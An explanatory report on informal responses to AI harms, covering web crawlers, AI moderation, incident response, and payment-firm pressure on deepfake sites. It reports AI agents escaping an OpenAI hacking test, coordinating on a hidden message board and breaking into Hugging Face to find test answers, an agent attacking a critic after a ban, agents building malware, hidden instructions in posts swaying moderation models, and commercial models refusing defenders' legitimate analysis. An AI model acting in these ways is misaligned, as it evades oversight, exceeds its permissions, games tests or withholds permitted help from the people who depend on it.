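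404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors banned an AI agent that had contributed articles, including one on the AI company Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method. The agent then posted several complaints on a blog and protested that its edits had "cited verifiable sources".

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Crawlers do not give volunteers more work to check, but somebody has to pay to serve the pages they copy. Stenberg said curl's website sends out 75 terabytes a month, largely to bots. At an illustrative price of 5 cents a gigabyte, that would cost $3,750 a month. The project does not suffer because a sponsor delivers its traffic, but he pointed out that many other projects have no such sponsor.

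A site owner cannot block AI crawlers with a robots.txt file. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. Compliant crawlers read it first and stay away from those parts, but the server will still send the pages to crawlers that don't. The technical standard for these files states that they are not a form of access control. A crawler can also give a false name or present itself as an ordinary web browser.

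Disguised crawlers make compliance hard to measure as well as to enforce. A site owner can search the server's records for crawlers that identified themselves and fetched forbidden pages anyway. But a disguised crawler looks like a human visitor in those records, so any measured rate of compliance is likely to be too high. Heavy bot traffic does not prove disobedience either, because many sites have never told crawlers to stay away.

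Some small sites have therefore put up technical barriers, such as proof-of-work tests. Anubis, a free program used by many open-source projects, makes a visitor's browser solve a small mathematical puzzle before the site shows a page. A reader barely notices a second's delay, but a crawler requesting millions of pages has to do millions of seconds of computing.

Puzzles add little to a crawler's costs. Solving a one-second puzzle for each of 10 million pages would take about 2,800 hours of processor time, which comes to about $110 at an illustrative 4 cents an hour. It would cost even less if a site let each visitor read many pages after one puzzle. Douceur's objection to puzzles as a test of identity also applies here, because a puzzle easy enough for an old phone is trivial for a company with a data centre. The barrier works mainly against crude crawlers that cannot run a page's scripts,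 and against operators who move on to easier sites.

Defenses against crawlers also hinder ordinary readers. People with slow phones wait longer, and those who turn off scripts for privacy or security may not get in. Picture puzzles can shut out blind readers, and a login requirement ends anonymous reading.

Blocking AI tools can also harm the site's owner, as may have happened to Shambaugh. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack on him in an article that attributed to him several quotations he had never written. His blog blocked AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* page, Ars Technica retracted the article and apologised, and one of the article's authors reportedly said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for the original words. The block may therefore have played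 no part in the error, but Shambaugh had spent part of the previous day trying to switch it off.

### Using AI to apply the rules

Volunteers might reasonably use AI to do some of the extra work that AI creates. In policy-as-prompt moderation, a community writes its rules in ordinary language and gives them to a general-purpose model, which decides whether each post breaks them. A moderator can change a rule by editing a sentence. OpenAI has released an open-weight model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which also gives reasons for its decisions.

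Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that using a model to apply moderation rules would weaken self-governing communities, partly for technical reasons. A model gives priority to its developer's instructions, which can override a community's rules. A post can also contain hidden instructions intended to change the model's decision.

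Their deeper objection is that moderators would lose practice at interpreting and revising their rules if a model decided cases for them. Volunteers learn what their rules mean by arguing over difficult cases, and they revise the rules as the community changes. With a model deciding, they may start wording rules to suit it, and may keep the instructions secret so that people can't evade them. Members would then live under rules they could not read or easily challenge. Because a model cannot be held responsible for its decisions, Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people who can be.

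They offer an argument but no measurements, though curl's experience supports part of it. In November 2026 the project received the results of an AI scan it had requested from Anthropic. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) says the scan reported 45 vulnerabilities. He later wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the team accepted only five. Another 36 were bugs but not security flaws, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

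The scan was therefore right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's definition. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project has promised its users and how they use the software. An earlier scan had the same weakness, since three of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were limitations that curl's documentation already described. A model might do better with clearer instructions, but someone with experience of these cases would have to write them.

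Communities also lose local knowledge when overworked moderators burn out and leave. Stenberg has written that curl's key maintainers are close to their limit and that his wife, for the first time, is worried about his hours. He has found AI review software useful in a supporting role, since it often spots another problem or two after human reviewers have finished. Fediverse moderators wanted AI to play much the same role. A community that uses a model to sort its reports could also have moderators decide a random tenth of them before seeing the model's answer. This would keep moderators in practice and show them where the model applies the rules differently from the people who wrote them.

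## Who responds to an AI incident when no agency is in charge?

Curl's volunteers can fix a flaw once they have confirmed it, because they decide what goes into the next release. People who discover an AI incident often lack that control. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or a file passed off as one, causes or nearly causes harm. For example, a researcher may find malware in a model that an anonymous user uploaded to someone else's site and that hundreds of people have already downloaded.

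A full response has five stages: detecting the problem, confirming that it is real, warning the people at risk, containing the problem and repairing the damage. People don't need legal powers to do these things on systems they control, but few control enough systems to do all five.

| Stage | Who can do it without legal powers | What remains out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone who can inspect public files, and companies watching their own networks | Private computers and other companies' records |
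| Confirmation | A second researcher, the host or the software's maintainers | The identity of someone using a false name |
| Warning | Researchers, hosts, journalists and computer emergency teams | People who downloaded the file anonymously |
| Containment | Hosts, developers and network companies, each on their own systems | Copies held elsewhere |
| Repair | Whoever maintains the software, then whoever runs it | Computers whose owners do nothing |

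Responders cannot safely skip confirming a report, because false alarms also do harm. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a repository that looked like malware. A reply explained that the 44-byte file demonstrated a bug in software that reads models, and that its page documented the bug and proposed a fix. The user apologised and admitted to not checking any of this before reporting. A moderator who acted on the report without checking it would have removed a useful warning.

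### The Conficker Working Group

The best-known precedent for a voluntary response is the group that fought Conficker, a self-copying program, or worm, that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many owners had not installed it. Each day the infected computers generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to send instructions.

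Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains began registering or blocking the addresses before the malware's author could use them, and in February 2009 Microsoft announced their alliance. None of them could order the others to help. The author soon released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across the domains of more than a hundred countries, and the group persuaded domain registries to block those too. But the new version also let infected machines pass instructions directly to one another, which no registry could prevent.

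In its 2011 *Lessons Learned* report, the group said its greatest success was keeping the botnet out of its author's control. It said its greatest failure was not getting the infected machines cleaned, since millions still carried the worm. About a hundred registries could cut off the addresses, but cleaning the machines required action from millions of owners, most of whom had never heard of the group. The success is also hard to measure, because the author may have abandoned the worm after it attracted so much attention.

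### Five malicious models in November 2026

People who download models are in much the same position as the owners of those Windows machines. In November 2026, two accounts uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. One began on 21 November, and the other, which was the larger operation, added its two models on 22 and 24 November (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

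On 26 November, the independent security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The larger operation behind them altered its models the same day, so anyone who had checked them when they first appeared would have had to check again. On 27 November, while the files were still online, Düzgün published the findings, a free scanner, and a list of signs that a computer was infected.

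By then people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. The headline called these downloads "victims", although Düzgün pointed out in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some downloaders may never have run the malware, and nobody knows how many computers it infected.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. Faisal reported that the download count had reached 2,807, which is 379 more than Düzgün had recorded. Some of the extra downloads may have come from researchers who read the warning and wanted to examine the files.

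On 29 November the German site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, where it had 173 downloads. The journalists checked the copy without downloading it. They compared its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one Düzgün had published, and the two matched. Hosts could do this automatically if they shared the hashes of files they disabled. The check would catch only identical copies, though, because changing a single byte produces a different hash.

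Downloaders had to repair the damage themselves. KIberblick advised anyone who found one of the models to stop using it but keep the file until they knew whether it was needed as evidence, and to reinstall the whole system if the malware had run. Düzgün's scanner can also rebuild a clean copy of a model without changing its weights. But the scanner was two days old and KIberblick had not tested it, so it told readers to inspect the code and run it in isolation.

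The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million, but it could detect only the kinds of malware it looked for, in files that were still online. Two days before the scan, the software company JFrog had found models that an AI agent was publishing to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. But within five hours of the first upload, the account had already returned under a new name, with a model that the site did not flag.

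Outsiders detected most of these cases. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake OpenAI model in May, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that further analysis found six more repositories with similar malware. In March, researchers found a malicious model that people had downloaded 108 times in three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records that the site's scanners had either found no problem or not finished checking. The researchers reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it, and to Amazon, whose cloud hosted the attacker's server. Reporting it to Amazon made sense because shutting down the server would cut the attacker off from copies that Hugging Face could no longer delete, much as blocking addresses did with Conficker.

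Security companies look for malware partly because finding it advertises their products, and independent researchers do so partly to build a reputation. These motives have produced a lot of free detection and some exaggerated headlines, but nobody is obliged to keep looking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents running on those models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The evaluation group METR later investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

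OpenAI had two chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to its technical report, responders traced an alert on 27 June to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert, on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a program that supplied software to the test environment. OpenAI took the program offline, reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

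Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, through a combination of security alerts that its staff sort with a language model. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. On 16 July it warned the public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and recommended that users replace their access tokens. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were.

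OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to examine what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI's network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on another company's service that OpenAI was investigating too. The two companies realised that they were probably working on the same incident.

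OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days. No authority was collecting it, so the two parts could be matched only if one company was willing to contact the other. Hugging Face's records already contained one of OpenAI's server names, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, but it shortened the search by coming forward. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stressed that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and published a warning.

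ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, then passed on Hugging Face's warning in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of heads of corporate security had reviewed. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and promised to notify those services' owners.

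Hugging Face could block the agents' access, but only OpenAI could shut them down. On 20 July its responders disabled the 311 repositories that made up the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Nobody could stop all use of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

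Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation does not settle whether the company handled the early alerts reasonably, because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away as part of containment.

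OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the teams paged should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alone might not have been enough, because people saw the alert of 27 June and decided to let the test run.

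### The models that refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

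Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face more cautiously wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it. The company has a commercial interest in this advice because it distributes open-weight models. It also has expert staff and powerful computers, which a small charity in the same position would probably lack.

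By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. Hugging Face had already contained the attack and begun reconstructing it with GLM-5.2. Developers could approve hosts and emergency teams in advance, so that responders would not have to prove their identity during an attack. However, an attacker who stole an approved account would get the same help, and a private company would still decide who counted as a defender.

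### A leak before the repair

Defenders who find a flaw in widely used software usually keep it secret until a fix is ready. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would work them out before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

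By 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation at that point. Limiting access probably helped some sites, though readers could not use them for a while. The attackers may also have been slower than everyone feared.

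A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more people need to prepare for the fix. If each person who knows about the flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. A maintainer who tells only a few people makes a leak less likely, but everyone else then has to install the fix in a hurry.

### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents could help responders recognise a problem they have seen before. The AI Incident Database collects published reports and groups those about the same event. It filed the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh as Incident 1373. The database relies mainly on news coverage, so an entry usually comes too late to warn the first victims. The number of entries also depends on what journalists find interesting, so a rise may reflect more attention to AI rather than more harm.

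The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. Its entry *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* covers AI Forensics' audit of undressing tools. The monitor labelled the story an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, on the grounds that the models had produced sexualised images without consent, including images of minors. But AI Forensics had tested the models on an AI-generated picture, and its own Spaces had returned only error messages. Similar tools were very probably harming real people, but these tests did not show it, so it would be misleading to count the monitor's incidents as confirmed injuries. The OECD marks its summaries as AI-generated and warns readers that they are not its official views.

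Neither kind of database can include what companies do not disclose. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another in May, two months before anyone outside the company had reason to look. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such behaviour and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Hugging Face could have learned from a shared log what to watch for. But logging would be voluntary, and critics, customers and courts might later use a company's records against it.

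### Can a fix reach a model's derivatives?

For ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers, who prepare a fix. This worked for the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited, because JFrog maintained the program and could produce patches for everyone who used it. Reporting a flaw in an open-weight model is more complicated, because the finder could tell the developer who trained it, the people who made derivative models, the hosts, or the companies whose products use it.

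*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because the same weakness often appears in several companies' models. But if a coordinator privately warned thousands of developers who had built modified versions of a model, the warning would almost certainly leak. It would be more realistic to warn the original developer, the main hosts and the largest users privately, then tell everyone else when there is something they can do.

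The possible responses depend on where the flaw is. If it is in the program that runs the models, one update protects every model that the program opens. If a file contains malware, hosts can disable it and search for identical copies. Flaws in the weights are the hardest to repair. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or add a filter for all its users at once. But when the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, existing derivatives do not change. Someone has to repeat each modification on the corrected version, which may require the original training data and money for computing.

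Suppose a model has 5,000 derivatives, the developer can reach the makers of half of them, and two in five of those makers redo their work. That corrects 1,000 derivatives and leaves 4,000 with the flaw. If the most popular derivatives were among the 1,000, the corrected ones would account for more than a fifth of total use, since a few models usually account for most of it.

Hosts could help by posting a warning on the page of every derivative that names the affected model as its base. The attribution norm would then serve safety as well as credit. Cursor's customers could not have known that a warning about Kimi K2.5 applied to them while Cursor left out Kimi's name. The warnings would also miss people who downloaded a derivative and never returned to its page.

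Some makers of models without safeguards would not want the fix. Stokel-Walker reported on thousands of such models. If a developer released a version whose safeguards were harder to remove, the people behind them could keep using the old version.

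## Can payment firms, app stores and network providers reach a service abroad?

Someone who sells fake nudes through a website depends on other companies, unlike someone who keeps running an old model on their own computer. These companies help customers find the site, sign in and pay, and one usually supplies the servers. Each can refuse to deal with the seller, even if the police in the seller's country take no interest.

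### What an undressing site depends on

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from AI-made non-consensual intimate images. It cites an audit of 85 undressing websites by the news outlet Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 such sites, of which 12 offered sign-in through Google, four through Discord and three through Apple. The sites took cards and cryptocurrency, and many charged extra for a faster queue or for removing the watermark.

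These services also need to keep attracting new visitors. Ding and colleagues cite a report by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 undressing services drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023, partly through advertisements and referral links on mainstream social media.

| Intermediary | What a refusal takes away | How the service can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | Card payments | Take cryptocurrency or find another processor |
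| App store | Easy discovery and installation on phones | Send people to a website |
| Advertising platform or search engine | New visitors | Pay existing users to recruit others |
| Web host or content delivery company | The servers that keep the site online | Move the files to another company |
| Domain registrar | The address people know | Register a new one |
| Sign-in service | One-click accounts | Ask for an email address and password |

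The service loses some business with each response. Suppose 900 of a site's 1,000 paying customers use cards, and 300 of them are willing to buy cryptocurrency instead. If the site lost its card processor, it would keep 400 customers. If the operator found another processor a week later, most of the other 600 might come back.

### A British fine and an American forum

Ofcom's case against 4chan, an American forum, shows how slow the legal route can be. It concerns age checks and paperwork, not AI, although one of 4chan's boards is a busy exchange for AI-made nudes. According to the American ruling excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan claimed over 20 million monthly visitors, more than 7% of them British (at least 1.4 million people), but the company says it has no operations or equipment outside the United States.

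On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk from illegal content. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that 4chan did not provide it and that Ofcom fined the site £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom imposed another £520,000, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. A judge dismissed the suit in September because American law generally protects foreign governments' agencies from such claims. He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

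Ofcom will probably struggle to collect its fines from 4chan. The judge noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament that if foreign courts obstructed collection, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats this as surrender in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Dawes did not say that Ofcom was dropping the case, but Byrne had good reason to be pleased 18 months after the first demand.

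Like 4chan, most providers that Ofcom has fined have not paid. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director of online safety, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Griffiths said Ofcom had concentrated on small, risky services, most of them abroad, and expected larger companies to be more likely to pay.

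The payment rate also understates the effect of the fines, because a company can obey the rules without paying. When Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, it announced that the provider had introduced age checks, which matter more than the money to the children the rules are meant to protect.

Collecting a debt abroad is slow because each step depends on the one before. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) says a company first gets at least 28 days to pay. Ofcom must then get a court judgment, identify people and assets in another country, and hope that a court there will recognise the British judgment. Some operators register their companies in places with few checks on ownership.

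A payment processor can stop handling a foreign service's payments without finding the owner, seizing anything or convincing a foreign judge, because it already has a contract with the service and usually reserves the right to end it. Ofcom can ask a court to order intermediaries to stop serving a site, but not over an unpaid fine alone, and no such order can shut the site down worldwide.

### How payment firms changed Civitai

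Civitai, which hosts image models, had a lot to lose if payment firms refused to serve it. It sold a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar, which people spent on generating images and on bounties, which are public offers of payment for a model or picture. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323 of these, about 7%, were for deepfakes of real people, mostly female celebrities. Some were for explicit images of those people, which Civitai prohibited.

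Civitai announced its first concessions on 23 April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors. Civitai also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

Despite the concessions, Civitai lost its card processor and announced that it would pause card payments from Friday 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that the site turned to cryptocurrency.

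Civitai then banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site attributed the decision partly to payment pressure and partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. Congress had just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. These overlapping causes make it impossible to tell how much of the change was due to payment firms alone. The timing suggests that they mattered, because Civitai had hosted these models for more than two years despite steady criticism and gave them up within about a month of its first concessions.

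In July a competitor, Tensor.Art, said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again attributes this to payment processors. Pressure from payment companies has an advantage over public criticism of a single host, because if several rivals depend on the same few companies, an uploader banned by one host may find the others restricting the same content.

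### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, and other users saved copies in that time. They had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the site first signalled changes. 404 Media found that hundreds of members were still saving models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face, using software that could move them in batches.

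The archivists gave the copies bland titles such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for an actress's name. They built a website where people could enter a model's old name, Civitai link or hash and get a link to the copy. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find the copies.

Researchers at the University of Zurich counted at least 50,000 deleted models of real people, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in ten. The share that survived is certainly higher, since archiving was continuing and many people had private copies. But most of the deleted models had apparently not reappeared on Hugging Face, and those that had were much harder for a casual visitor to find.

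Later studies found many more copies elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites that host or list image models and identified 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% had copies or listings on more than one site. About 12% remained available through CivArchive after the original host had banned them. CivArchive links to model files held elsewhere and publishes no content policy. Wang and colleagues saw a mass move to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first concessions.

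Only 935 of the models were of real people, and most of the rest produced other sexual content, so these percentages may not apply to deepfake models. The researchers searched for words such as "nudify", so they would have missed most files called "Test model". They found only 621 harmful models of any kind on Hugging Face. Hugging Face may have removed some of the re-uploads before the search, though *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up after removals. Tensor.Art still had 781 harmful models in the data, which ran to May 2026, so its restrictions had not removed them all.

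Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied the 4chan board where people ask strangers to undress women in photographs. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 4,216 working links to models users had shared there. Almost all the links to explicitly sexual models led to a single archive. Of the shared models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

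That figure overstates how often deletion fails. The researchers counted only working links, so their sample could not include models that had vanished everywhere. It does show that people who want banned models know where to find them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) adds that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. Three-quarters of the requests for these resources came from people who wanted to make images themselves. The ban may have caused the rise in mentions, but many other things changed that summer.

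Civitai's ban made these models less convenient to find and removed an easy way to earn money from them, but it did not delete them. No study has measured whether fewer women became targets as a result.

### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that in November 2023 the site held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, which users had watched more than 1.5 billion times. On 5 May, a notice on its homepage said the site was closing because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and data had been lost. The operators said they would not relaunch.

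Ding and colleagues suggest that providers could shut down undressing services in the same way. Providers could interrupt these services, but this closure probably lasted because the site's data was lost. An operator with a good backup might have been back online within days. Nobody has publicly identified the provider that withdrew or established its reasons.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for MrDeepfakes users on 4chan and two unnamed sites. To estimate how much deepfake activity each site would have had if MrDeepfakes had stayed open, they combined activity from other pornographic sections, weighted so that the combination closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the closure. They then compared this estimate, known as a synthetic control, with the actual number of posts over the next five months.

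| Site and section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Two other sections of site B, for celebrities and for fakes, showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

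The increases are consistent with users having moved, but they do not prove it. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week before the closure, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one. Site A's rise had already begun in March. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April, and because there were so few sections to compare it with, its result had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. Civitai's changes also fell in the same period.

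The study also counts posts rather than viewers, so it doesn't show how much the closure reduced the audience for videos of the victims. That depends on how many of the people who watched those 1.5 billion videos found another site. The evidence does rule out the most hopeful outcome, in which closing the biggest site would make activity fall everywhere. MrDeepfakes had opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018.

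### When payment firms refuse lawful material

Critics of payment pressure object that a few companies can remove lawful material from sale without a public rule, a reason or an appeal. Civitai's first round of bans gives this objection some support because, besides incest, it covered pictures of hypnosis, menstruation, and guns pointed at people, none of which requires a real victim.

Computer game shops faced the same pressure in July 2025. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io because the two shops sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned content that might break the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. itch.io, which sells independent games, hid all its adult titles from search while it reviewed them, including some unrelated to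 the complaint. It did not warn their developers first.

Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but expected shops to prevent unlawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, said that Mastercard had not agreed to speak to it directly, and that the payment processors between them had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand.

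Both accounts may be true, because a card network can write a broad rule, a processor can interpret it cautiously, and a shop can remove even more games to be safe. The maker of a banned game then has nobody to appeal to, because each company can blame another. Processors also have little reason to defend a small customer, since they earn a few cents on each sale and could lose access to the card network.

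Payment firms have a much stronger case for refusing undressing sites, which have identifiable victims and often break the law. They could do so under a narrow rule against nonconsensual sexual images of real people. They could also tell a merchant which item broke the rule and have a different reviewer hear any appeal. In urgent cases, they could still suspend the merchant immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

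### Tools that nobody has to pay for

itch.io restored its free adult games first, because payment companies had no part in distributing them. Free AI tools have the same advantage. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, volunteers known as "wizards" made nudes for strangers without charging, and the most productive of them posted 780 items. A processor can't punish them by withholding payments they never receive.

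Using software that guesses which model made an image or video, researchers attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan. These models are open-weight and free, and people who run them on their own computers lose almost nothing when a payment firm, app store or network provider refuses to serve them.

Bans on models of particular people also matter less than they did. Cui and colleagues classified 56% of the images and videos as showing non-celebrities. Users don't need to train or download a model of a classmate, because newer tools can undress or animate her from a single photograph.

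Some people still lack the hardware to run these models themselves. By the researchers' figures, a popular image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and an early version of Wan needs 24, which many home computers lack. People without such a machine have to find a volunteer to run the model or use a website, whose operator usually has running costs.

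## Which AI harms can informal enforcement not deter?

Payment firms and web hosts can put pressure on a website operator who has customers and running costs, but some people who misuse AI have neither. The threat of exclusion doesn't deter people if they have almost no chance of being punished, would lose little by being excluded, or would gain more from a single breach than they could later lose.

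Anonymity reduces the chance of punishment, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh never had to give a name. A thief who plans to empty one company's accounts and retire has no use for a good reputation. People in a government hacking unit keep their salaries and their state's protection whatever other programmers think of them. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Criticism may encourage people who enjoy a community's anger, as the uploader who told Bluesky users "then don't post" apparently did.

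Irreversible harm is a problem even when sanctions deter almost everybody, because punishing the few who go ahead does not undo it. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model and sanctions deter 99% of them. If the remaining 100 send spam, there is far less spam than there would have been. But if each of them has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, such as an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If sanctions deterred 99.9%, the chance would still be almost 10%.

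### Releases that nobody can take back

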